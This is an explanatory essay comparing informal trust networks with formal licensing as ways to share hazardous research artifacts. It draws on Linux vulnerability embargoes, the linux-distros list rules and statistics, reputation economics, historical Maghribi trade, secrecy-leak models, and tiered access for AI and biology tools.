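# Trust networks and formal licensing for sharing hazardous research artifacts

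## What is shared, and who decides who gets it

Some research products are useful both to people who defend against harm and to people who want to cause it. Engineers can use code that breaks into a computer to find what to repair, and laboratories can use a live virus to test a vaccine. Researchers have often shared such material privately with people they know or people a colleague will vouch for, with little law governing the exchange. Governments control some of the same material through licences. Comparing the two methods is now relevant to AI as well, because someone has to decide who may hold a powerful model or the data that evaluators use to test it for dangerous abilities.

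Someone who finds a software flaw must choose whom to tell before publishing it, as a bug in Linux, the operating system on many of the world's servers, shows. On 23 March 2026 the security company Xint reported the bug, later named Copy Fail, to the security team of the Linux kernel, the system's core, and included a working exploit. The bug let an ordinary user of a machine take full control of it. In *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*, James (2026) quotes Xint's Brian Pak as saying that the company learned only afterwards that such details are not automatically passed on to the distributions, the packaged versions of Linux that most people run. UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability Copy Fail* (2026) reports that the main kernel was fixed on 1 April, the bug was published on 29 April, and attacks had been reported by 30 April. Several large distributions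 had no update ready at publication. If Xint had warned them, more users would have had a fix that day, but more people would also have known about the unrepaired flaw before then.

The exploit in that story is a hazardous artifact, meaning a research product (code, a sample, a dataset, a model) that could help someone cause serious harm. The gatekeeper is the person or body that decides who gets the artifact and how much of it. In a trust network, members share artifacts with one another, admit newcomers who have a good reputation or whom a member vouches for, and enforce their rules mainly by excluding people who break them. A member who vouches for a newcomer puts their own standing at risk. Under formal licensing, a public authority grants access under published legal criteria, inspects the people it admits, and can seek legal penalties against those who break the terms.

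Telling nobody is a poor option. The Copy Fail bug had been in distributions since 2017, and silence would have left it there for someone else to find. In biology, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that broadly suppressing dual-use capabilities could impede medicine and defensive research, and that too much secrecy obstructs independent safety work. Evaluators face the same problem with their own tests. *BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark of how readily AI models give away dangerous biomedical detail, keeps its unredacted high-risk prompts out of public repositories but provides for controlled access for auditing and replication, without which outsiders could not check its results.

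### Leakage, capture and the lone discloser

Leakage occurs when an artifact, or the information needed to rebuild it, reaches someone the gatekeeper did not admit. It can be accidental. In October 2026 Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, a programme that collects software flaws, apparently sent several unpatched Linux bugs to a public mailing list instead of the private security list, according to Slashdot's *Several Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Accidentally Posted To Public Kernel Mailing List* (2026).

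Sometimes it is hard to tell whether a network leaked. On 7 May, a week after Copy Fail became public, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim sent details of two further flaws, together called Dirty Frag, to the distributions' private list. They were under embargo, an agreed period of secrecy, until 12 May. The same day, an outsider published an exploit for one of them. Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026) described this as a third-party leak, and iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* described it as an accidental breach. The outsider, SiCk, disagreed in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (2026), reporting that the exploit was built from a fix already in a public code tree, with no contact with anyone on the list and no knowledge of the embargo date. That is SiCk's own account, but it fits the other dates, since Kim had submitted patches to the networking developers' mailing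 list before writing to the distributions. If it is right, the public fix revealed the flaw, and the network could not use its main penalty, exclusion, because no member had leaked anything. Independent rediscovery, in which an outsider finds the same thing unaided, also leaves nobody to exclude and can look just as much like betrayal.

The other failure is capture, in which access decisions serve the gatekeeper, some of the members or a state instead of their stated purpose. Bostrom (2011) observes in *Information Hazards* that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and cites the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's argument that insiders value secrets partly because access gives them status and power. Capture is harder to detect than leakage because outsiders cannot easily judge a refusal to share something secret.

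Bostrom's essay also supplies the standard term for this danger. An information hazard is a risk that the spread of true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The hazard may come from specific data, such as the genome of a lethal virus, or from an idea alone, such as using fission to make a bomb. Discussion can also be hazardous if it draws an attacker's attention to the most promising part of the published literature. Clumsy attempts to suppress information can have the same effect, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the information is worth having.

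The more people hold a secret, the more likely it is that one of them will release it by mistake, even if they all mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the hypothetical example of vaccine researchers who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details spread. The unilateralist's curse is this tendency for the most optimistic member of a group to decide for everyone. Suppose that release is harmful, with a true value of −1, and that each holder's estimate of the value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The probability *p* that a single holder wrongly judges release to be beneficial is then about 16%. Among *N* holders, the chance that at least one makes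 this mistake is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is about 50% for four holders and 58% for five.

Those figures assume that holders judge separately and act on their first estimate. People in a trust network can instead talk, vote or defer to a coordinator, which is roughly what Bostrom and colleagues recommend. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* goes further and disputes the common belief that the curse affects all agents, however carefully they reason. Bostrom and colleagues also concede that past unilateral action may have done more good than harm. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers when most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds its reply on this concession. In the model, the reverse problem arises if every member holds a veto, because the most pessimistic one can then block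 a disclosure that would have helped.

### From personal trust to state licence

Arrangements for sharing hazardous artifacts run along a spectrum, from a private message between friends to a permit with a criminal penalty behind it.

| Arrangement | Ground for admission | Who decides | Usual consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal trust | Reputation, or a member's vouching | The holder, or existing members | Exclusion and lost standing |
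| Contract club | A suitable employer and a signed agreement | The body that runs the club | Loss of access, perhaps a civil claim |
| Identity check | Verified identity, institution and purpose | Whoever hosts the artifact | A closed account |
| State licence | Published legal criteria | A public authority | Loss of the licence, fines or prosecution |

Most real arrangements mix these, often through tiered access, in which different classes of vetted user get different amounts of the artifact. *The Human Vulnerabilities & Exploits (HVE) Framework* (2026) describes a registry of the methods fraudsters use to manipulate people. Authenticated researchers and defenders can access its catalogue of attack patterns. Profiles of what makes a person susceptible are more sensitive, because banks can use them to decide whom to protect but criminals could use them to choose targets. The registry shares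 these profiles only with vetted bodies such as banks, victim-support organisations and police, under signed agreements that it can revoke.

Several schemes of this kind have appeared in biology in quick succession. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose three tiers of checks on users of biological AI tools, modelled on the "know your customer" checks used against money laundering. The bio programme of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) wants developers to restrict models that add to biosecurity risk to validated users. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) summarises the NTI framework as having four risk levels, with requirements rising from no checks to documentation of each project with institutional oversight. The same commentary, by an academic who sits on promotion committees, argues that these committees reward open code and open model weights,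 and that most would give little credit for controlling access. University laboratories build many of these tools, so the people whom the framework would make gatekeepers have a career reason to decline.

### Three answers

The first advantage of a trust network is speed. When the Dirty Frag exploit appeared, Kim obtained the distribution maintainers' agreement to full disclosure that same day. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that committees at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) can take months to review a request for human genetic data. Members of a network also tend to understand what they are handling, while official rules have at times required non-experts to apply vague standards. Networks can also cross borders. Bostrom and colleagues argue that deferring to national law on an international question recreates the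 unilateralist's curse among nations, because the most permissive nation decides the outcome. As an example of scientists coordinating without such laws, they cite the moratorium on recombinant DNA research that American microbiologists agreed to in mid-1974, which held until the Asilomar conference settled on guidelines in February 1975. The moratorium is good evidence that scientists can restrain themselves without a statute, but weaker evidence that they can keep a secret, because it was a public agreement to stop certain experiments.

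Bloomfield and colleagues argue for licensing, or something close to it, with rules clear enough that similar cases get similar answers and an arbiter that neither funds scientists nor is hostile to them. Researchers would have guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. The rules would also bind private companies, which many American biosafety policies do not cover because they apply only to institutions that take government grants. An applicant rejected by a trust network can expect none of these protections. Exclusion also does not deter people who never wanted to join, whereas legal penalties apply to them as well as to rejected applicants. But a public body does not necessarily provide published criteria or an appeal. Government employees staff the NIH committees, which are slow, and scientists have complained that some of their decisions seemed arbitrary or aimed at disfavoured lines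 of study. Bloomfield and colleagues cite such institutions as warnings, and the independent Pathogen Data Board they propose would have to do better.

Open publication removes the gate, so there are no privileged insiders. The kernel security team comes close to this position. Kroah-Hartman (2026), also in *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*, explains that the team gets a bug fixed and merged into the main code, and its role ends there; it announces nothing to anyone. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, has long favoured similar openness. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain why disclosure often works for software: engineers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, updates carry it to users easily, and attackers might well have found the flaw anyway. Copy Fail met the first two conditions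 but fell short on the third, because the fix had been public for four weeks and still had not reached many of the machines that needed it.

### Four properties of an artifact

None of the three answers suits every artifact. Which one fits depends largely on four properties, most of which appear in some form in Shevlane and Dafoe's framework.

How long a secret must be kept varies widely. The distributions were asked to keep Dirty Frag under embargo for five days. Data showing which mutations make a virus spread faster has no such end date if no vaccine is expected. The threat of exclusion deters a member from leaking only while membership is worth more to them than leaking, and over decades people retire, quarrel and change employers. Secrecy can also end abruptly for good reasons. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift their restrictions on data about any pathogen that causes a significant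 outbreak.

It also matters whether anyone can recall a leaked copy or make it harmless. A patch makes an exploit useless on every machine that installs it. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 publication that showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one, where the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that algorithms and data are easy to copy once they exist, and suggests that users of sensitive AI systems work only through monitored cloud access. For pathogen data, Bloomfield and colleagues similarly propose that researchers bring their code to a secure environment and take out only checked results. Hidden watermarks could help trace a stolen copy to its source, but not recall it.

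The number of people who need the artifact also matters. A software fix may require dozens of distributors, and each extra holder adds another chance of carelessness or of a well-meant mistake of the kind the unilateralist's curse describes. However, some artifacts can be used by people who don't hold them. A thousand scientists may query a model on its developer's servers while only the developer has the weights. A laboratory that has to grow a virus must have the virus itself.

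Finally, secrecy achieves little if outsiders can recreate the artifact. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, but two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published their version. Pathogen data may be harder to replace. Bloomfield and colleagues report that Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, was poor at tasks involving human viruses because its training data left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (a group that includes animals, plants and fungi), and that further training on human-infecting viruses improved its predictions. Someone without the sequences would have to obtain them first, and laboratory measurements of what each mutation does are costly to produce. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publication most helps attackers who can use a finding but could not make it themselves. The size of that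 group depends on the available tools. Xint presented Copy Fail as a success for its automated analysis software, though James could not tell how much of the work the software had done.

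## How reputation can keep a secret without law

A trust network cannot imprison anyone and often has no contract that a court would enforce, so its members need their own reasons to keep quiet. Economists have studied a similar problem among merchants who trade where courts are weak or absent. They usually explain cooperation there by repeated dealing, since someone who cheats gains once but loses the later trade that a good reputation would have brought. In *Governance Institutions and Economic Activity*, Dixit (2009) writes that for cooperation to last, a person must earn more each year by cooperating than they would from an annuity bought with the one-time gain from cheating.

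### The price of a leak

Suppose that a member could gain *g* by leaking an artifact, perhaps as a bribe. Membership is worth *V* a year to them, and the network expels any leaker it can trace, which it manages with probability *q*. The discount factor, *δ*, is the value today of a dollar due in a year's time, so at *δ* = 0.9 next year's dollar is worth 90 cents now. An expelled member loses *V* next year and every year after that. Those losses are worth *δV* + *δ*²*V* + *δ*³*V* + … today, which adds up to *δV*/(1 − *δ*). A member who weighs only these amounts keeps quiet if

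*g* < *q* × *δV*/(1 − *δ*).

In a hypothetical case, early warning of software flaws is worth $100,000 a year to a security company, with *δ* = 0.9. Permanent exclusion would cost the company $900,000 in present value. If the network traces one leak in ten, the expected loss from leaking is $90,000, and any larger bribe would make leaking worthwhile. If it traces half of them, the bribe has to exceed $450,000. Raising *q* from 10% to 50% deters leaks as much as making membership five times as valuable, and it may be easier, for example by giving each recipient a slightly different copy. Dixit similarly argues that if a group of traders knows somebody cheated but cannot identify the cheater, it can only use blunt punishments, which may not deter any individual trader.

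*V* should count only how much more membership is worth than a member's next best option. In his lecture notes *Economic Governance 2*, Dixit (2007) shows that partly improving the formal legal system can make informal agreements harder to sustain, because it gives cheaters a better alternative if they are caught. Suppose a new licensing scheme would give the security company access worth $60,000 a year if the network expelled it. Expulsion would then cost the company only $40,000 a year, and at *q* = 0.5 the largest bribe it would refuse would fall from $450,000 to $180,000. Licensing could therefore weaken a trust network that runs alongside it, unless the licensing authority also turns away anyone the network has expelled.

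Deterrence also weakens as a member nears retirement. Someone who plans to retire after one more year has only *δV*, or $90,000, to lose, and at *q* = 0.5 a bribe of $45,000 is enough. The condition covers only members who weigh the gain from leaking against the expected loss. It has little bearing on a member who leaks on principle, and none on one who leaks by accident, such as by sending an email to the wrong address.

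The threat of punishment also depends on other members carrying it out. If A betrays B, C and D must stop dealing with A too, even though they lose a useful colleague. In theory the group can solve this by punishing anyone who fails to punish, but Dixit doubts that such codes work fully in practice. Princeton University's Honor Code requires students to report cheating in examinations and treats silence as a violation, yet surveys found that over 60% of respondents would not turn in a friend. Trust networks have a similar problem because they admit people through friendship and vouching, and those ties make members reluctant to accuse each other. A member who vouched for a leaker has a further reason to stay silent, since exposure would damage their own standing.

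The gatekeeper also needs an incentive to be honest. Dixit models a paid intermediary who tells traders whether a prospective partner has cheated before. That partner can bribe the intermediary to keep quiet, so the fee has to be high enough that losing a customer for good costs the intermediary more than one bribe brings in, but low enough that customers still gain from staying honest. A volunteer who coordinates a trust network earns no fee, so only concern for their standing in the field deters them from taking a bribe. Paying the gatekeeper, however, creates a risk of capture. Dixit notes that a profit-seeking enforcer can extract high fees by threatening to withdraw protection, and a gatekeeper who controls access to something valuable could do much the same.

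### When a state compels a member

A government can change the sum without offering a bribe. Suppose that it orders a member to hand over an artifact and that refusal would cost the member *F*, through a fine, the loss of a market or a prison sentence. The member now complies if

*F* + *g* > *q* × *δV*/(1 − *δ*).

If the security company above has nothing to gain from sharing and *q* = 0.5, any penalty over $450,000 is enough to make it share. If the state uses the artifact quietly and forbids the company to mention the order, *q* may fall to 0.1, and a penalty over $90,000 is enough. Even certain detection raises the threshold only to $900,000, because a network cannot take away more than membership is worth. A state can usually set *F* well above that. Reputation alone is therefore unlikely to stop members from obeying laws that oblige companies to report software flaws to a government.

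Expelling a member that a state has forced to share artifacts stops later ones from flowing to that state, but it does little to deter the next member who receives such an order. The network can refuse to admit anyone subject to laws that allow these orders, but it then loses their expertise and leaves their users unprotected. It could also try to punish the state. Dixit describes how medieval merchant guilds did this: if a ruler violated one trader's rights, the whole guild stopped trading there. Since each trader lost money by staying away, the ruler could tempt individuals back with special deals, and the guild had to threaten to boycott members who broke the boycott. A modern network would need similar discipline from companies that may earn far more in that country than they gain from membership.

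### How long a secret lasts

Even a network whose members all have good incentives will leak sooner or later. If *n* people hold a secret, each leaks it at a rate of *h* a year, and outsiders rediscover it at a rate of *r* a year, the probability that it is out after *T* years is

*P* = 1 − exp(−(*nh* + *r*)*T*).

The formula assumes constant rates and independent events. Leaks and rediscoveries then occur at a combined rate of *nh* + *r*, and the chance that none occurs in *T* years is exp(−(*nh* + *r*)*T*). Reputation lowers *h* by discouraging deliberate leaks, but *h* cannot fall below the rate of accidental leaks.

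If 60 people hold a secret, each has an illustrative 1% chance of leaking it per year, and nobody else rediscovers it, the chance of exposure is about 1% over seven days, the length of a short software embargo, and about 95% over five years. Other group sizes give the following results.

| Holders | Seven days | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% | 10% | 39% |
| 60 | 1.1% | 45% | 95% |
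| 200 | 3.8% | 86% | over 99.9% |

A network that accepts a 5% chance of exposure can share a secret with 267 such people for a week, but with only one for five years. That would severely limit the sharing of AI model weights if their developer needed to keep them secret for years.

Rediscovery by outsiders limits how well a small group can keep a secret. If outsiders would find the same thing at a rate of 0.5 a year, a secret shared among ten holders has the same 95% risk of getting out over five years as one shared among sixty with no rediscovery, because *nh* + *r* is 0.6 in both cases. Cutting the group further would barely reduce the risk, and it would still exclude defenders who could have used the information. A high rediscovery rate is therefore a reason to share more widely and keep the secret for a shorter time.

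The weakest assumption is that leaks are independent. If all 60 members read the secret on one server, an intruder who breaks in gets everything on it at once, including other secrets the members thought were unrelated. At an assumed 2% a year, the server alone creates a risk of almost 10% over five years, however few or trustworthy the members are. Such a theft also weakens deterrence, because the network may be unable to tell whether the server was hacked or a member was disloyal. Correlation can also make multiplying *h* by *n* overstate the chance of at least one leak, because members who work in one office under the same security rules will tend to make mistakes at the same time.

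Real data on *h* are scarce. The best-known attempt to estimate something like it is *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016, *PLOS ONE*), which models how long a large group could hide a fraud such as a faked moon landing. The model resembles the formula above with *r* set to zero, since it leaves out discovery by outsiders. But Grimes first calculates the chance that at least one person leaks within a year, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, and then uses that probability as the yearly leak rate, so the rate can never exceed one a year, however large the group. For 60 people at 1% each, this gives a risk of about 90% over five years, compared with 95% from the formula above.

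Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that insiders had exposed: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis, and misleading forensic work at the FBI's laboratory. Grimes assumed that each secret's chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time it came out. For PRISM, with 30,000 people over six years, and Tuskegee, with 6,700 people over 25 years, *p* is about four in a million per person per year. For the FBI case, with 500 people over six years, it is about 245 in a million. At the lowest rate, and with a 5% risk of exposure, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years, and 125 could keep one for a century.

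A comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), soon pointed out that Grimes had put a changing leak rate into an equation that holds only for a constant one. As a result, some of the published curves showed the probability that a secret had come out falling over time, which is impossible. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) replaced the equation with one that adds up the changing rate over the whole period, and maintained that the conclusions stood because they assumed a group of constant size. That is right about the equation, but another commenter in the same thread objected that three cases, one with a rate more than 50 times the others, could not support a general value of *p*. Using the FBI rate reduces the largest group that could keep a secret for five years at 5% risk from about 2,500 people to 42.

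The fullest critique is by the philosopher Hagen (2022), who argues in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that a sample of only exposed secrets can't be used to estimate how often secrets survive, because nobody can count the ones that did. That bias makes *p* too high, although counting an agency's whole staff as insiders, when few of them knew the secret, makes it too low. Grimes anticipated both problems and judged that the second outweighs the first, which is plausible but hard to check.

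Hagen also discusses an objection by another philosopher, M Dentith, that the people who exposed these secrets were not conspirators. Frederic Whitehurst, for example, revealed fraud at the FBI laboratory but had taken no part in it. This suggests that *n* for a trust network should include colleagues, assistants and system administrators who can see an artifact, as well as listed members. Unlike Whitehurst, who was exposing wrongdoing, a member who leaks an exploit usually has no such justification.

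For 60 people over five years, Grimes's rates imply a risk of between 0.1% and 7%, compared with 95% at the illustrative rate of 1%. None of these numbers is a forecast for a particular network. The comparison between short and long secrets is much more reliable, because five years brings about 260 times as much exposure as seven days whatever the value of *h*.

### Why trust networks stay small

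Members of a trust network have to know a good deal about each other, and this gets harder as the network grows. A network of 20 members has 190 possible pairs, while one of 200 has 19,900, about a hundred times as many. If a coordinator checks everyone personally, the larger network needs only 200 relationships, but it then depends on that person's judgement and time.

*Relation-based versus Rule-based Governance* (Li, 2003) builds a theory of economic development on these costs. Under relation-based governance, people make personal, largely unwritten agreements and rely on what they privately know about their partners: whether a partner has kept promises before, whether the partner can still afford to, and where to find the partner and their assets if things go wrong. Under rule-based governance, strangers make explicit, standardised agreements and an impartial state enforces them. Trust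 networks are mostly relation-based, and formal licensing is rule-based.

Relation-based governance takes little work to set up, because two friends need no legislature or courts. But people must screen and monitor each new partner, which takes more effort as they run out of people they already know. In Li's account, a businessman deals first with his brothers, then his cousins, then people from his home town or his classmates, and finally strangers. He cannot delegate the screening and monitoring, because his knowledge of each partner is personal and hard to pass on. Under rule-based governance, writing laws and running courts takes a lot of work, but enforcing one more standard contract adds almost none, so beyond some number of partners it takes less work overall than relying on relationships.

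Within a small circle, relationships have an advantage over law because two partners can act on anything they both observe, whereas a court can act only on what an outsider can verify. A member of a trust network can stop sharing with a colleague who has grown careless with passwords long before there is enough evidence to revoke a licence. Stable membership also helps, because people who expect to deal with each other for another decade have much more to lose from cheating than people who may soon move on. Li cites an association of Toyota's parts suppliers that had about 156 member firms in 1973 and lost only three of them by 1984.

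The drawbacks come from the same source. Li points out that partners have reasons to hide what they know from outsiders, both to protect a valuable relationship and to cover up failures. Since testing a new partner is costly, members also find it hard to leave, which gives them little influence over whoever is in charge. Capture could go unnoticed for a long time in such a network. Replacing the network is also risky, because newcomers can break up the old relationships before rules are ready to take their place. Li uses this gap to explain the Asian financial crisis of 1997, when financial liberalisation had disrupted relation-based systems in countries that had not yet built working rule-based ones. The theory is about whole economies, so it supports the point about trust networks only by analogy.

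Dixit's book *Lawlessness and Economics* contains a formal model of the same limit, which Dixit summarises in the lecture notes. Traders are spread around a circle. They meet near neighbours more often than distant people, and news that someone has cheated is less likely to arrive the further it has to travel. Each trader deals with one random partner and then another, and cheating the first hurts the trader only if the second has heard about it. In a small enough circle, everyone is honest. Past a critical size, adding people usually reduces the distance over which traders stay honest, as well as leaving the most distant pairs without protection. A trader's second partner may now be a distant newcomer who never hears that the trader cheated a neighbour, so cheating neighbours becomes safer.

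Groups of intermediate size fare worst in this model because they are too large to police themselves and too small to justify the cost of outside enforcement. A trust network that grows because its work is useful could end up in this position, with too many members for gossip to reach and no authority ready to take over enforcement. In the model in *Legal Institutions* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson, 2023), people want the largest network they can sustain because it offers more chances of finding a profitable partner, although each new member lowers the chance of meeting any one partner again.

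### Did the Maghribi traders manage without courts?

The most cited historical evidence that reputation can replace law comes from eleventh-century Jewish merchants who traded across the Muslim Mediterranean. Their letters survived in the Cairo Geniza, a store of discarded documents in an Old Cairo synagogue. A merchant often had to entrust goods to an agent in a distant port, who could steal them or lie about the sale price. In 1989 the economic historian Avner Greif argued in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* that a "coalition" of these traders, the Maghribis, kept such agents honest. Its members hired only each other as agents and refused to employ anyone who had cheated a fellow member. They paid agents well enough to make the work worth keeping. If a known cheat later traded as a merchant, agents could cheat him without harming their own reputations.

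Greif's examples include Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem accused of embezzling a Maghribi's money. According to Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, merchants as far away as Sicily cancelled their dealings with him, and he complained in a letter that nobody had been repudiated as much as he had. He later cleared his name but had little success rebuilding his business. A network that hunts for leakers could do the same harm to an innocent member, particularly if an outsider independently rediscovers the secret and it looks as though someone leaked it.

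Edwards and Ogilvie (2012) reject Greif's account in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*. They argue that none of his examples shows that a coalition existed, and that the traders used the legal system to enforce agreements with their agents. They accept that some merchants formed a network of trusted associates who helped to enforce contracts informally. They maintain that Abūn's accusers had taken him to court, and that the traders known to have rebuked him were 315 miles away, much nearer than Sicily.

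Greif replies that the word Edwards and Ogilvie read as "court" is *majlis*, which could mean any gathering place, and that the usual Hebrew term for a court of law does not appear. Greif also denies having claimed that the Maghribis never went to court, and counts only four disputes over agents in Jewish courts, and none in Muslim courts, among the sources that Edwards and Ogilvie cite. An earlier rebuttal, *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008), found that legal activity of any kind took up less than 1% of the documents' content. Edwards and Ogilvie answer that the surviving papers are too skewed a sample to show how much the traders relied on law. This objection is serious because people put documents into the Geniza unsystematically, but it makes it equally hard to show that courts mattered much.

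Jessica Goldberg, a historian of the Geniza merchants, takes a position between the two. In *Making Reputation Work*, Goldberg (2011) concludes that the merchants' collective reputation mechanism did help to enforce agreements, though in a different role from the one Greif proposed. In later work, she found no evidence that the community had ever excluded a full merchant or had the power to do so, and she described reputation as a minor addition to markets and legal institutions. If she is right, the most famous case of enforcement by exclusion may not have involved exclusion, which is the main penalty in trust networks.

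The analogy is also weak because a copied secret is harder to trace than missing goods. A Maghribi merchant whose goods disappeared knew which agent had been holding them, even if he could not prove theft. When someone copies a secret, the owner still has the original, may not learn of the copy for months, and then has dozens of possible suspects. So *q* in the incentive condition was probably much higher for the traders than it is for a network that shares exploit code. Their history is better evidence that people will protect a valuable reputation than that a network can find out who has betrayed it.

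It may also show that a reputation system can be large. For *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, Bernstein (2019) read about 200 of the letters and found that traders were closely connected within each port, with a few ties between ports. News of bad conduct could collect in each port and reach the others through those few ties, with far less effort than keeping every trader informed about everyone else. Bernstein argues that this could have supported long-distance trade with little help from courts, and without a formal coalition or any power to exclude. The argument shows how such a system might have worked, but leaves open whether fear of gossip kept the agents honest. A trust network could adopt the same structure, with small groups that know their own members well and a few people who pass warnings between them. The warnings would have to travel much further than the artifacts,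 since every extra group that receives an artifact adds its members to *n*.

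## Closed mailing lists for unpatched software flaws

People who find flaws in open-source software use linux-distros, a private mailing list, to warn the makers of Linux distributions before telling the public. Hyunwoo Kim reported Dirty Frag to the list in May 2026. This modern trust network publishes how long it kept each flaw secret, whereas the Maghribi traders left only scattered letters. Openwall, the security-software project that hosts the list, publishes its rules and membership in *Operating system distribution security contact lists*. The 20 member distributions range from volunteer projects such as Debian and Arch Linux to teams at Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. A companion list adds FreeBSD and three other non-Linux systems.

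### One report from start to finish

Anyone can write to the linux-distros mailing list, but only members can read it. A researcher who has found a flaw in the Linux kernel must first tell the kernel's security team and wait for a fix. The researcher can then write to the list if the flaw is still secret, at least moderately severe, and something distributions can act on. Minor flaws should go straight to oss-security, a public mailing list that every member is supposed to follow. A message to linux-distros must propose a publication date no more than 14 days away. Openwall prefers embargoes of under seven days and considers one day a reasonable minimum.

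The reporter can encrypt the message with the list's public key. The server decrypts it and encrypts a separate copy for each subscriber with that person's key. Each subscriber is an individual, not an address that forwards mail to a team. Anyone who intercepts a copy on its way to a member can read only the headers, including the subject line. An intruder who controlled the server could probably still read reports as they arrived. The encryption also doesn't help trace a leak, because every member decrypts the same text.

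Members may tell a colleague only if that person has to help fix the flaw for the distribution's users or, in rare and extreme cases, help protect the infrastructure those users depend on most. The colleague must first agree to the same terms. Members may not tell other departments or paying customers. They also may not add an unexplained fix to their products early. Doing so would hint at the flaw and let a company sell its customers protection that everyone else lacked.

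Any sharing or use beyond these limits counts as a leak. A member responsible for a leak must immediately tell the reporter and the list, investigate, and report how far the information spread and what will prevent a repeat. Openwall sets no fixed penalty. The duty to report works best for accidents, where a prompt warning lets everyone else publish a fix before attackers exploit the flaw. A member who had sold a report would have reason to stay silent, so someone also needs to watch for leaks. Members divide this and other jobs among themselves. Amazon, with SUSE as its backup, monitors public channels for signs that a flaw has leaked or that someone has found it independently. Gentoo reminds reporters when a publication date is close. Several of the backup posts are vacant.

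On the agreed date, the reporter must describe the flaw on oss-security in enough detail for people outside the list to fix it. Reporters who shared a proof-of-concept exploit, which is working code that demonstrates an attack, may hold it back, though Openwall encourages them to post it within 30 days. The members' private discussion may also become public. The Linux kernel security team, by contrast, keeps reports and the discussion of them confidential permanently, according to the kernel documentation's *Security bugs*. Because publication is compulsory on linux-distros, its members know about flaws only a few days before the public does, and outsiders can later see what the members knew and when.

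### Who gets in

A distribution that wants to join must meet nine criteria:

1. It is an actively maintained, Unix-like operating system that makes substantial use of open-source components.
2. People outside its own organisation use it.
3. It has a public record, at least a year long, of fixing security flaws and releasing the fixes within ten days of the flaws becoming public.
4. It is not just a rebuild of another distribution, unless it can show that membership would let it release fixes sooner.
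5. It takes part in public security communities, and at the very least follows oss-security.
6. It accepts the list's policy.
7. It is willing to do a share of the work, preferably in an area it names in advance.
8. It can handle encrypted email.
9. Somebody suitable vouches for at least one of the people applying on its behalf.

The ten-day test is the criterion most closely tied to the list's purpose. A week's warning does almost nothing for the users of a distribution that takes months to release a fix, so admitting that distribution would only increase the number of people who know about the flaw. Anyone can check a distribution's record from public sources. The first criterion excludes companies that sell security products but do not make an operating system, which is the group Microsoft's advance-notice programme is meant for.

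Besides passing these tests, an applicant needs someone to vouch for them. The voucher must either be on the private list already or have been active on oss-security for years with no tie to the applicant's distribution or employer. Openwall asks vouchers to be confident that the applicant is trustworthy, will use the list properly and will contribute. Once a distribution has one representative on the list, that person can vouch for teammates. Only the first person from each distribution therefore needs an outside voucher, and a large company could then add staff whom nobody else on the list has met.

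Applicants make their case publicly on oss-security, where anyone can question them or object, as happened with CloudLinux and CoreOS. This makes it harder for members to capture the process, because a member that wanted to keep out a commercial rival would have to argue against it publicly. Outsiders can also help check applicants, since they can judge a public track record without knowing the applicant personally. The closed list resembles a licensing authority in admitting members under published criteria, but it has no inspectors, legal penalties or formal appeals for rejected applicants.

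### 139 reports in ten months

Openwall (2026) logged 139 reports to the two lists from January to October 2026. The median embargo was 6.73 days, but a few very long ones raised the average to 8.62. From January to July 2025, Openwall (2025) counted 44 reports with a median embargo of 7.01 days, compared with 91 reports in the same months of 2026. Members thus handled about twice as many reports without keeping them secret for noticeably longer.

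The number of flaws rose faster than the number of reports because projects began to bundle several flaws into one report. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, sent four reports in March, each about one flaw. In June they sent a single report about 18 flaws, and in October one about 24.

The log measures the time between a report's arrival on the private list and its appearance on oss-security. This can differ from how long the flaw stayed secret, as it does in the most extreme cases.

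| Report | Days | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| shim and GRUB2, which start a computer | 57.65 | The reporter asked for 90 days. The report appeared seven weeks after the planned date, under a title calling it "AI slop" |
| Linux kernel, March | 49.69 | Planned for 31 March, posted on 7 May |
| Kata Containers, July | 43.40 | Planned for 20 July, posted on 23 August |
| BusyBox | 42.07 | Planned for 27 July, then withdrawn, and posted on 24 August |
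| GNU sed | 31.98 | Already public elsewhere after 11 days |
| Dirty Frag | 0.17 | Planned for five days, ended when an outsider published an exploit |
| Linux kernel, May | 0.14 | Planned for 20 May, then brought forward to "now" |
| rsync | 0.07 | A notice of corrections to an earlier release, with no embargo proposed |

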